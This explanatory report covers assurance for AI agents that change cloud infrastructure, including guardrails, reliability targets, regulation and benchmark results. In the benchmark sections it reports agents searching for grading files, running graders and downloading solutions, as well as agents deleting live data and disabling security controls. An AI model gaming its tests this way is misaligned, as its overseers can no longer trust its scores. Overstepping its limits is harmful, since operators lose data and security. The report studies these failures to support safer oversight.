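# Assurance for AI Agents That Operate Cloud Infrastructure: Requirements, the Limits of Prompting, and Neural-Symbolic Guardrails

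## How AI agents change cloud infrastructure

An AI agent for cloud infrastructure is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that calls software tools in a loop to read or change a company's cloud resources. The company rents these computing resources from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Operations teams use agents to find the causes of outages and, more recently, to repair them. The systems can be very large. United Airlines, a customer quoted by AWS, has more than 500 AWS accounts and 20,000 functions (small programs that run on demand). The permissions that let an agent restart a failed server can also let it erase a database, so a company that grants them needs good reasons to believe the agent won't do that. Engineers use the term "assurance" for the work of providing those reasons.

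### The control plane, declared state and access roles

Customers of a cloud provider remotely manage the machines they rent by sending requests to the control plane, the interfaces and services used to create, change or delete cloud resources. In the terms AWS uses for its audit log, creating a storage bucket (a container for files) is a control-plane action, but uploading a photograph to it is not.

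*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares the lowest layer of this interface to an operating system's system calls, because every task a customer performs is ultimately carried out through its requests. A "get" request returns data, such as a list of servers or a log. "Post", "put" and "delete" requests create, update and destroy resources. Much of the safety problem comes from requests that change state, because a wrong write alters a system that people are using, whereas a needless read wastes time or, at worst, reveals a secret.

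Few engineers write raw requests. They click through a web console, type commands or call a code library, and for anything large they tend to use infrastructure as code, which means files that declare which resources should exist and how they connect. A tool such as Terraform compares the declaration with the resources it manages and issues the requests needed to make the resources match. The engineer does not have to work out the order of the steps, which is convenient but hazardous. For example, Azure rents out cheap "spot" virtual machines that it may take back at short notice. To turn a standard machine into a spot machine, an engineer edits one attribute in the Terraform file. Azure cannot make that change to a running machine, so Terraform destroys the machine and builds another. Yang and colleagues warn that users might expect a live update here. They also describe drift, where the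 actual state differs from the declared state because someone altered a resource in the web console without updating the file.

Kubernetes applies the same declarative idea to running applications. Developers package a program with everything it needs into a container, and Kubernetes manages which machines run the containers and how many copies there are. It grew out of Google's experience with two internal systems, Borg and Omega (Balasubramanian, 2026, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*). Systems of this type recover from faults by restarting a component, moving it to another machine or running spare copies. If an operator declares five copies and one dies, Kubernetes starts a replacement, but it will also promptly remove every copy if an agent changes the declared number to zero.

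Whether a request succeeds depends on the identity that sends it. An access role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on, often for a limited time. AWS recommends read-only roles for investigations. A separate AWS policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, supplies the elevated permissions for changes that an operator has approved. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) reproduces the policy's text, which allows every operation on every resource except most operations in nine services that deal mainly with accounts, identities and credentials. AWS treats these permissions as an upper limit and narrows them for each approved action. Even so, a role only determines which operations an identity may request, and does not account for whether a volume is unneeded or holds the company's only backup.

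### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program looks in that text for a tool call, which names an operation and gives its arguments. The program runs the operation and adds the output to the model's next input. A check on the agent's behaviour can therefore take place after the model requests an operation but before the program runs it.

In an example from AWS, an alarm fires because a service is returning too many server errors. The agent tests one hypothesis after another against telemetry, the measurements and records that running systems emit. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* lists metrics, logs, traces (records of a single request's path through many services), code changes and deployment history as the agent's sources. In the example, the agent finds that a database is refusing writes beyond its capacity and that the trouble began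 with a recent deployment. Within five minutes of the alarm, it posts the cause and the offending code change to the team's chat channel, and suggests either switching the database to capacity that grows on demand or rolling back the deployment.

The case ends with a recommendation. An agent with permission to act would then call a tool, such as one that changes the database's capacity setting. The tool returns a success or an error. The agent then reads the telemetry again, and if errors persist, it forms a new plan and makes another call. This feedback lets an agent recover from its own mistakes, but the loop usually ends when the alarm clears, and a harmful change can also clear an alarm.

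### Current products and their work

AI agents in cloud infrastructure are best known for repairing incidents. AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, also reviews code changes before deployment and recommends configuration changes, such as tighter alarm thresholds. In an AWS example of scaling, all requests queue at a single copy of an application during traffic spikes, and the agent recommends a Kubernetes autoscaler that adds copies as demand grows. A specialist agent for FinOps, the management of cloud spending, helps reduce costs and is still in preview.

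This product gained the ability to make changes only recently. AWS's *Document history* gives 25 August 2026 as the date of the documentation for directed actions, which the agent carries out at an operator's request. Takayama tracked the agent's permission updates and found that all the earlier ones expanded only what it could read. On 2 December AWS documented mitigation plans that run one stage at a time and can be rolled back. For each action, the agent states the exact operation, the target and the steps to undo it, and nothing runs until an operator approves.

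Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping services running), has two modes. In review mode, it proposes an infrastructure change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft calls review mode the default and recommends it for production systems, which serve real customers. But incident response plans and scheduled tasks, where an agent does much of its unattended work, default to autonomous mode. If a team creates a response plan without changing this setting, the agent acts without asking wherever its permissions allow. Microsoft reports that it runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. These figures show heavy use but not how often the agents make harmful changes, which a cautious customer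 would most want to know.

According to Google Cloud, Gemini Cloud Assist troubleshoots incidents and automates operations through Terraform and the command-line tools for Google Cloud and Kubernetes. It includes a FinOps agent that analyses spikes in spending. InfoQ (2026) reports that a related database agent carries out fixes once engineers have approved them.

Human approval is the safeguard these products share, but it slows the agents down. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes users who feel that it defeats the purpose of automation, because the agents spend their time waiting for people. A company that wants fewer approvals without more accidents needs another way to catch bad changes.

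### Neural and symbolic guardrails

A guardrail is a check that can stop an agent's action. A neural guardrail uses another language model, or a smaller classifier, to judge whether a proposed command looks dangerous. It can detect hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, and it can handle messy input. However, its verdict is probabilistic, so the same command may pass one time and fail the next. A plausible explanation attached to the command may also change the verdict.

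A symbolic guardrail is a check, written in ordinary program code or formal logic, that always gives the same result for the same input. One example is the policy feature of AWS's AgentCore, a platform for running agents. It checks the agent's tool calls at a gateway and blocks them all by default. Customers then write rules, in a language called Cedar, that allow particular calls under particular conditions. AWS's reason for this design is that the approach scales only if people find the rules easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. However, a rule covers only the facts its author included, so a rule that allows the deletion of unattached volumes will also allow the deletion of one that holds a backup.

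A neural-symbolic system, also called neurosymbolic, combines a model, which makes a proposal, with code or logic with fixed rules, which constrains or checks it. In the system Miller (2026) describes in *How Neurosymbolic AI Keeps AI Coding Agents Honest*, the language model interprets what people write and translates it into formal statements, and a reasoning engine proves or refutes them. Miller gives the example of two software requirements, that users receive notice of all account changes and that users may opt out of notifications. A model can translate both into logic, and the engine can then prove that they conflict for every possible user without testing individual cases.

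Miller works at AWS, which sells such tools, and his description of the result as "provably correct" needs a qualification. The engine's proof covers only the formal statement, so if the model mistranslated the sentence, the system is still wrong even though the proof is sound. The same caution applies to AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on 1 December 2026. Customers set behavioural guidelines for their agents, the service converts them into rules, and automated reasoning verifies that the agents stay within those rules. Wheatley relays the company's promise of "100% certainty", but that certainty can extend only as far as the rules and the model of the system behind them.

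Yang and colleagues argue for applying this division of labour to cloud operations. They hold that prompting alone is not enough, and that high assurance requires guardrails and a mixture of neural and symbolic steps. In their design, an agent first tries out approaches in a test environment. It then writes its plan as a symbolic program, which other software can check against formal policies before anything runs on the live system. Their experiments measured how often early agents, based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, completed tasks on virtual machines, but did not test the proposed guardrails.

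"High assurance" is a stronger property than a good success rate. Suppose an agent handles 999 of 1,000 incidents correctly and deletes a customer's records in the other one. It works by most everyday standards, but few companies would leave it unsupervised in their production systems. High assurance concerns the worst outcomes, and there are two ways to provide it. The design can rule an outcome out, for example by leaving no route for a deletion request to reach the database, or testing can put an upper limit on the outcome's probability. Setting such a limit takes many trials. If 3,000 independent trials produce no harmful changes, they support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the harmful rate is below about one in 1,000, but only if the trials resemble the live work. Both kinds of claim come with evidence and assumptions that others can examine.

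### The orders database

An invented incident illustrates the kind of situation guardrails must handle. An online shop keeps its orders in a production database. The database still has a public internet address from an old migration, but a firewall allows connections only from the shop's application servers. One night, an engineer cleaning up the firewall deletes the rule that allows those connections. The application can no longer reach the database, so customers cannot check out, and an alarm triggers the agent.

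The agent reads the logs and finds connections timing out, which is typical of a firewall that silently drops traffic. It correctly concludes that a rule is missing. It then proposes a rule that opens the database's port, the numbered channel on which the database listens, to all addresses. This would restore checkout and clear the alarm, but it would also let anyone on the internet try passwords against the shop's customer records. Such a rule is convenient because application servers come and go as load changes, which makes their addresses hard to track, and a rule for all addresses is certain to include them. Setup guides often use one to get a first connection working. The correct repair is the same operation with a different value in one field, which specifies the addresses that may connect.

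Takayama staged a similar incident on a demonstration system. He deleted a database's inbound firewall rule, and the AWS agent diagnosed the fault and planned to add a rule. AWS then refused to run the plan because adding an inbound rule was not on its list of supported actions, so it would have refused the rule whether or not it was safe. A guardrail's refusal of a safe change is called a false block, and it does harm of its own during an outage.

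The agent's readings also show that the orders database has filled 97% of its disk. A full disk would stop the database from recording orders even with the firewall repaired. The agent tries to enlarge the disk but gets an error because the shop has reached its account's storage limit. Looking for space to free, it finds a large volume with "old" in its name. No server is attached to the volume, and nothing has read from it in fourteen months. The agent proposes to delete it.

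The volume holds the only copy of the orders from before the migration, which the finance department keeps for tax audits. The agent's case for deleting it is again reasonable, because clearing out unattached volumes is routine cost-saving advice and everything the agent can measure suggests that somebody forgot this one. Telemetry records use, and an archive may go unused for years. The reason for keeping the volume is in a finance document that the agent has never read. An operator can withdraw a bad firewall rule within minutes, although this doesn't undo any copying of data in the meantime. If the volume is deleted, the shop cannot get those orders back.

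## What an agent must achieve in reliability, speed and scale

The online shop with the missing firewall rule could tolerate an agent that sometimes blames the wrong component for an outage, but not one that deletes the only copy of the shop's order history, however many outages it had repaired before. Engineers therefore need both invariants and statistical targets. An invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every change, such as having at least one restorable copy of the order history. A statistical target limits how often something may go wrong over a period, such as by requiring that customers can reach the checkout 99.99% of the time.

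An invariant must always hold, unlike a target, which allows some failures by design. Invariants are also harder to write than they look. The rule "Never delete the last backup" requires an inventory of which volumes are backups and what each one backs up. A check that relied on the cloud provider's labels would have allowed the shop's deletion.

### The requirements

Most requirements have a part that suits an invariant and a part that suits a target. The numbers in this table are examples for the shop.

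| Requirement | Invariant | Statistical target |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The database never accepts connections from the public internet | The agent's repair ends 95% of incidents, with no related alarm in the next 24 hours |
| Consistency | Symbolic guardrails give the same proposal the same verdict while the system's state is unchanged | Ten runs on the same incident lead to the same repair at least nine times |
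| Limited blast radius | One change affects at most one service | 99% of failed changes affect under 1% of customers |
| Reversibility | No irreversible change runs without a person's approval | 99% of rollbacks finish within five minutes |
| Audit records | Every change leaves a record that the agent cannot edit | Engineers can explain 95% of incidents from the records within an hour |
| Response time | An expired approval never authorises a change | The agent diagnoses 95% of alarms within five minutes |
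| Cost | No incident uses more than $50 of model calls | The median incident costs under $2 |
| Simultaneous changes | Two changes never modify the same resource at once | Guardrails decide 99% of proposals within two seconds at peak load |

To act correctly, an agent must do more than clear an alarm. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, warns that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they need reboots. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026), which studies agents in the automated pipelines that build, test and release software, proposes reporting the share of failures an agent resolves and its time to repair, along with the faults it introduces, recurring problems, human overrides and violations of the limits on its actions. A company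 that tracked only the first two measures would learn little about the damage an agent causes.

The agencies also warn that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, because of chance in the model or small differences in its context. An engineer who replays an incident to find out why the agent chose a bad rule may see it choose a good one, which is one reason to require records made at the time. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete one.

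Reversibility became a public concern in August, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned about an agent that had taken an unexpected action. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the agent removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request, and then could not undo the removal. The stakes were small, but an agent that deletes a storage volume raises the same problem.

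The agent must also not change its own limits, an invariant that protects all the others. Barnes and colleagues found no publicly documented system that lets an agent alter deployment policies, approval gates or rollback thresholds without human approval. They worry that this restriction may erode gradually. A team may first let an agent write patches, then edit the pipeline's configuration, then adjust a threshold, and each step looks reasonable to the people who take it.

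When many agents work at once, changes that are each safe alone can cause harm together. Suppose the shop has two copies of its old orders, and two agents looking for disk space each choose a different copy to delete. Each agent confirms that the other copy exists, then deletes its own target. Both checks were right when they ran, but the shop now has no copy. Software can prevent this by letting only one such change proceed at a time, though this slows the work. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, point out that the number of such interactions can grow with the square of the number of agents (200 agents form 19,900 pairs).

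Telukunta and colleagues suggest tracking k, the average number of further errors that each error triggers. If k stays below one, errors die out. At k = 0.5, one initial error leads to about two in total, and at k = 0.9 to about ten. Above one, errors can spread through the fleet. In a scenario they assembled from separate reported failures, one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and writes this to a shared store. Other agents read the entry and lock accounts, and thousands of plausible-looking tickets reach the human staff. People cannot check everything at that volume. If a fleet proposes 1,000 changes an hour and each takes three minutes to review, the company needs 50 reviewers on duty at all times.

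### Error budgets and the arithmetic of rare failures

An availability target of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of outage a year, which engineers call the error budget. At 99.9% the budget is nearly nine hours, and at 99.999% it is about five minutes. The five minutes the AWS agent had to post its diagnosis after the alarm would use about a tenth of the 53 minutes, before anyone repaired anything. If the on-call operator then takes 20 minutes to wake up, log in and approve the repair, the wait uses another 38%. Two or three such incidents would use up the year's budget.

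The same budget has to cover outages that the agent causes. Suppose each change is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful change in n is then 1−(1−p)^n, which is 63% for p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000. An agent that gets 99.99% of its changes right will thus probably cause some harm in its first 10,000 changes, which is about a year's work at 27 changes a day. The budget covers a half-hour outage, but no budget covers the loss of the order history. To reduce the chance of any harm in those 10,000 changes to 1%, p would have to be about one in a million.

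To show such a low rate of harm, testers would run the agent many times and hope to see none. If the true rate were p, the probability of no harm in n trials would be (1−p)^n. Testers can reject, at 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. Setting (1−p)^n = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1−p), which is about 3/p for small p. For p = one in a million, testers need about three million trials without harm. If one trial causes harm, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

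Three million trials of five minutes each would take 28 years if run one at a time, or ten days on a thousand parallel copies of a test environment. A large cloud provider could afford that. But the result would apply only to the version of the agent tested, since a new model, prompt or tool could change the rate. It would also be valid only if the testers recognised every harm. If they notice only half of the harmful changes, they need twice as many trials. Almost any test would miss the harm in deleting the shop's archive, because nothing breaks until a tax audit.

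It is also unclear what the trials should contain. Reliability is classically defined as the probability of operating without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that applying this definition requires agreement on what counts as a failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, all of which agents lack. Failure is hard to define because an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. The mix of demands is unknown because the tasks are open-ended, and the operating conditions are not fixed because the software around the agent keeps changing. Three million trials with the wrong mix of tasks would give a precise estimate of reliability, but not for the work the agent will actually do.

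It is also doubtful that the trials are independent. Suppose the three million trials are 3,000 incidents, each run 1,000 times, and that an agent's runs on any one incident nearly always end the same way. The testers then have little more information than 3,000 trials would give them, and can claim only that the harmful rate is below about one in 1,000. The more consistent an agent is, the less testers learn from repeated runs about how it will handle new incidents.

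In live work, agents that share a base model may all make the same mistake, a risk that Telukunta and colleagues call monoculture. If the 10,000 changes in the earlier example came in 100 batches of 100, and each batch succeeded or failed as a whole, the expected number of harmful changes would still be one a year. The chance of any harm in the year would fall from 63% to about 1%, but a failure would harm 100 services at once. A company could run such a system for decades without harm and take that record as evidence of safety.

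Aviation has long faced this problem. Rabanser and colleagues cite its target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. Certification therefore also examines how engineers designed and built the system. The equivalent for cloud agents is a design that rules out the harmful change. Such a design works only if the check between the model and the control plane is correct and cannot be bypassed. Both conditions are easier to examine than the model's behaviour in every possible incident.

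### What researchers have measured

Testing can still show how an agent behaves in ordinary work, but an average success rate leaves out much of this behavior. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures across them. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often and how badly it breaks its constraints.

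The measure of consistent outcomes shows how reliability differs from accuracy. The score for each task is (2q−1)², where q is the success rate over repeated runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, while three successes out of five score only 0.04. Consistent failures are easier to manage. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, the team can send those to people, but if it fails on a different tenth each day, the team has to check everything.

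The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, so an agent that is 90% sure of a wrong answer scores 0.19 on that task. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where the worst violations have a severity of 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average and instead treat any worsening in it as a hard constraint. An agent that destroys data in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99 on safety, and averaging in high scores on other measures would make even that small deduction hard to see.

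They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 general-assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

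Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Across runs, the agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders. The order may not matter when an agent looks up a fact, but in infrastructure, deleting a volume before backing it up can lose the data.

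The results on robustness are more encouraging. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, though several surprisingly lost accuracy when the same instruction was reworded. Recent models' confidence also became more accurate on average. On GAIA, however, they got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, which a team needs if it wants to let the agent act alone whenever it is confident. Token and time use also varied widely between runs on GAIA, which makes a cost limit hard to set. Telukunta and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits at the gateway that handles the agent's calls, not in the prompt.

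The most recent models broke constraints less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare, but the sample was small. With 26 tasks run five times each, even zero violations in 130 runs would show only that a model's violation rate is below about 2.3%. If runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome, that limit rises to about 11%. Another language model judged the violations and may have missed some. Neither benchmark involves cloud infrastructure, and each model ran in only one agent program per benchmark. The study is therefore better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how often an operations agent would do harm.

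Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models will not necessarily be reliable enough. They accept that a model that is always right is trivially consistent, but say that models remain well short of that on realistic tasks and that harder tasks keep arriving as models improve. How much reliability a company needs depends on whether the agent acts on its own. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant to an engineer who reviews its suggestions, yet unacceptable if it acts without review.

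### Adjusting autonomy to the error budget

Telukunta and colleagues propose basing how much an agent may do unsupervised on its record. They extend the error budget from minutes of outage to bad decisions. If the target is that 99.9% of decisions are acceptable, then 10,000 decisions allow (1−0.999) × 10,000 = 10 bad ones. Ordinary failures count against the budget, as do actions based on invented facts, policy breaches and cost overruns. The agent's autonomy depends on the remaining budget and never increases as the budget shrinks. The shop might let its agent restart servers without approval while more than five of the ten remain, require approval for every change when one to five remain, and allow only reading at zero.

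The budget rule is attractive because it ties trust in an agent to evidence and reduces that trust automatically after a bad week. The six cyber agencies recommend something similar: expand an agent's access in phases, evaluate it continuously, and take autonomy back after failures. How well the budget rule works is unknown. Telukunta and colleagues draw on experience running such mechanisms at a very large company, but their three empirical studies classify reported failures, available tools and public deployments, and do not test the rule on a running fleet.

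An error budget gives no warning of rare disasters. At a target of one bad decision in a million, 10,000 decisions give a budget of 0.01 bad decisions. The budget stays full until the first disaster, which uses a hundred times that amount. A plain count also treats a cost overrun the same as a lost backup, and it includes only the harms that somebody has noticed. The rule suits frequent, mild and visible errors. Invariants have to stay outside it, with the same protection however well the agent has been performing.

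### Legal requirements and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. One recital gives the example of fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres, which suggests that the legislators were thinking more of physical protection than of software operations.

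The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the term from 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. On that reading, the shop's agent does not qualify. An agent that runs the cloud systems behind an ambulance dispatch service may well qualify, even if its provider sells it as an efficiency tool.

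The high-risk duties are not yet in force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the listed systems. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL includes critical infrastructure among the systems whose date moved from 2 August 2026. Telukunta and colleagues use the old date for the human-oversight rule. Systems already on the market by the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Providers update agents often, so the meaning of "significantly" will matter a good deal.

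Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU face a more immediate duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA has no special rules for AI agents, but Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their information systems in a controlled manner, including changes made by an agent. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them, so an agent probably could not approve its own proposals. It is less clear whether an automated policy check can count as the approval.

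Standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are generally voluntary for private companies. Telukunta and colleagues describe a NIST-led initiative on agent standards that identifies three main difficulties: agents' chains of decisions are opaque, agents can behave unexpectedly when they interact, and people cannot practically oversee them in real time without aid.

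The six cyber agencies' joint guidance, which the American agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is not binding either, but it is stricter than current practice. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before system resets or the deletion of critical records. It also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) allowed for agents to gain more autonomy later, after starting with lower-risk uses.

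Taken literally, the May guidance would rule out an agent that repairs a production database at night, which is close to what cloud providers now sell. But the agencies also recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which could allow an agent to do some production work. Restarting one of five identical servers is low-risk even in production, but deleting an unidentified volume is dangerous even if the system seems unused.

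## How well agents perform infrastructure tasks in tests

Researchers use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, to measure how well agents operate infrastructure. In a typical operations benchmark, researchers deliberately break a running system and give an agent a limited time to repair it. Results from 2026 range from above 90% on some measures to below 3% on others. Much of that spread comes from differences in the criteria for success and the time allowed.

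### Repairs that last

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a command-line program that runs it as an agent. The 12 tasks include restoring power to a server by remote control, repairing a damaged storage array and recovering a database from its log. Each configuration attempted each task three times, with full administrator rights and usually a 30-minute limit. Scripts then inspected the system the agent left behind.

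Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the Claude Code program had the highest mean score, 89.2%. The weakest configuration averaged 45.5%. These means include partial credit and give harder checks more weight, so an attempt that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest one may score only about 53%. Fable 5 completed 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly. It was perfect in all three attempts on eight tasks, in two of three attempts on two more, and in none on the other two.

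Gao and colleagues also sorted the individual checks by purpose. Agents passed 91.5% of the functional checks, which test whether the service works again. They passed 80.9% of the durability checks, such as whether the repair survives a restart, and 38.9% of the cleanup checks, which test for leftovers from the incident or the repair. All the cleanup results come from the two tasks that Fable 5 never completed perfectly, so the 38.9% describes only those tasks. One of them recreates a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the registry that other machines relied on. Many agents restored the data service, but only one attempt in 54 also removed the marker that recorded the incident as open.

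A few agents took destructive shortcuts. Another language model reviewed the 16,511 commands in the surviving logs, and the researchers kept 27 of its warnings. Three were for destroying files, for example by deleting live copies of a database's contents or wiping a machine so that it would rejoin its cluster. Two were for switching off a security control across a seven-machine system to get past one faulty profile. The other 22 were for looking for the test's grading files. One configuration ran the grading script, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues left these attempts in the results, so some scores may be too high.

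The small count of 27 warnings may understate the hazards, because the logs cover only 515 of the 648 attempts and the reviewing model may have missed some. Ordinary commands also did damage. In the database task, 13 of the 18 configurations opened the damaged database before copying its recovery log in at least one attempt. Opening the database can trigger an automatic cleanup that discards the data needed for the repair. A guardrail that allows every diagnostic command would not have prevented this.

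Costs varied even more than scores. The cheapest configuration cost $0.82 for all 36 attempts, while the most expensive cost $193.93 and ranked only eleventh. Fable 5 cost $57.82, or about $1.61 an attempt. xAI's Grok 4.5 came second with a mean score of 84.3% and cost about $0.43 an attempt. A model's price per word is a poor guide to its total cost because a stuck agent keeps calling tools, and one attempt ran to 1,630 steps.

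The tasks ran on physical servers, virtual machines and containers in a research facility, not on a commercial cloud's managed services. Gao and colleagues plan to add tasks that use managed services. They did not test any OpenAI models.

### Single incidents with hidden causes

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. The problems come from planted defects that the agent can find and fix, such as a wrong network port in an application's settings, a fault in Kubernetes itself or a disk that sometimes fails to read. In some older benchmarks, a tool creates the symptoms, for example by repeatedly killing a program, and the only cure is to stop the tool. The researchers can also add noise to SREGym's problems, meaning brief disturbances that are unrelated to the failure and clear up on their own.

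The hardest problems include metastable failures, which continue after their trigger is gone. In one, a hotel-booking application waits only 50 milliseconds for each internal reply and retries up to 30 times. While it is handling 3,000 requests a second, a brief processor shortage delays the replies. Every request then times out and retries, and the retries alone keep the system overloaded after the processor recovers. To end such a failure, an agent has to connect the bad setting with the limited capacity that made it dangerous. None of the agents identified both the setting and the capacity limit in any metastable problem.

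Each agent submits a written diagnosis and then a repair. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. Passing requires at least seven yes answers, so a diagnosis that gets one of these topics entirely wrong fails. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program grades the repair by checking whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, using measures such as the share of user requests that succeed.

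Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model had the best diagnosis rate, at 72.6%. With the same model, STRATUS, a specialist agent that can undo a failed repair and try again, had the best repair rate, at 78.5%. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs, and STRATUS did so in 54.8%. Noise reduced these rates to 53.7% and 39.6%, because the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause.

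Unfamiliar failures lowered success rates more than noise did. The three strongest pairings of agent and model got both parts right in 58% to 64% of runs without noise on 34 problems taken from older benchmarks, but in 15% to 28% of runs on 13 problems of kinds new to SREGym. When a disk was failing, they attributed the problem to the application's code and never examined the disk.

Agents also repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed. In some cases they noticed that the problem persisted and tried something else. In others they applied a standard remedy for the symptom, which worked for reasons they had not understood. An agent's explanation of a change can therefore be wrong even when the change helps, which is a reason for a guardrail to check the change itself.

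These models date from early 2026. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 tasks with a one-hour limit. The broken systems were an online shop, a business-management application and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. A repair has to pass an outcome gate, which measures errors and delays under live traffic for three minutes after the agent stops. It also has to pass a safety gate, which restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, checks that protected data is intact and fails any agent that went beyond its permitted scope.

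The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. With so few tasks, that figure could be off by about 20 percentage points either way, but even the top of that range is below the 95% repair target in the online shop example. The safety gate is meant to catch repairs like the shop agent's firewall rule, which would have passed the outcome gate because it restored checkout.

Comparisons with people are scarce. Fu and colleagues cite one from DBA-Bench, a test of database repair in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. They also cite R2Act, a study in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

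### Many faults at once

On-call engineers seldom receive one clearly described incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, four times as often at the end as at the start. About six faults were active at once on average, and up to 11 at the peak. The benchmark removed each fault after four to 12 minutes. The agent had to infer from a stream of alerts when each fault began. The benchmark ran the agent every 120 seconds and gave it 110 seconds to work.

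For each fault, let a be 1 if the agent links one of the fault's alerts to a distinct incident, b be 1 if it names the exact service and component at fault, and c be 1 if it repairs the fault before the benchmark removes it. Each is otherwise 0. The fault's score is (a + ab + abc)/3, so a repair counts only if the agent has also completed the other two stages. The run's score is the average fault score times 100. Attempting a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment, halves the run's score, but no agent tried one.

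The researchers compared ten methods. Nine use a language model, and each of those was run with two different models. The best, Keep-agent with the Kimi K2.5 model, scored 41.3. It linked 77.5% of faults to an incident and located 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. In the main comparison, a fixed runbook with no language model repaired the most faults, 2.4%. It looks up each alert in a table and carries out the listed action, such as rolling back a deployment when errors rise. It scored 33.5, higher than every method except Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5.

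Keep-agent combines fixed rules with a model. The rules group the alerts into incidents, and the model then proposes causes and repairs in one call. Another method used the same prompt and data but had the model group the alerts too, and it scored 23.5. With the other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, Keep-agent scored 31.3 and the second method scored 8.2. This is unusually direct evidence that giving part of an operations task to ordinary code can improve the result, although it concerns sorting alerts, not preventing harmful changes.

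Most agents acted, and more than half of their actions targeted a service that was faulty at the time, but they usually chose the wrong remedy or chose the right one too late. In one case, Claude Code found the right service but made two useless configuration changes and proposed a patch that the test's policy layer rejected. It rolled back the bad deployment about two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect. Some methods left users worse off than having no agent, and the worst increased the amount of failed or slow traffic by about half.

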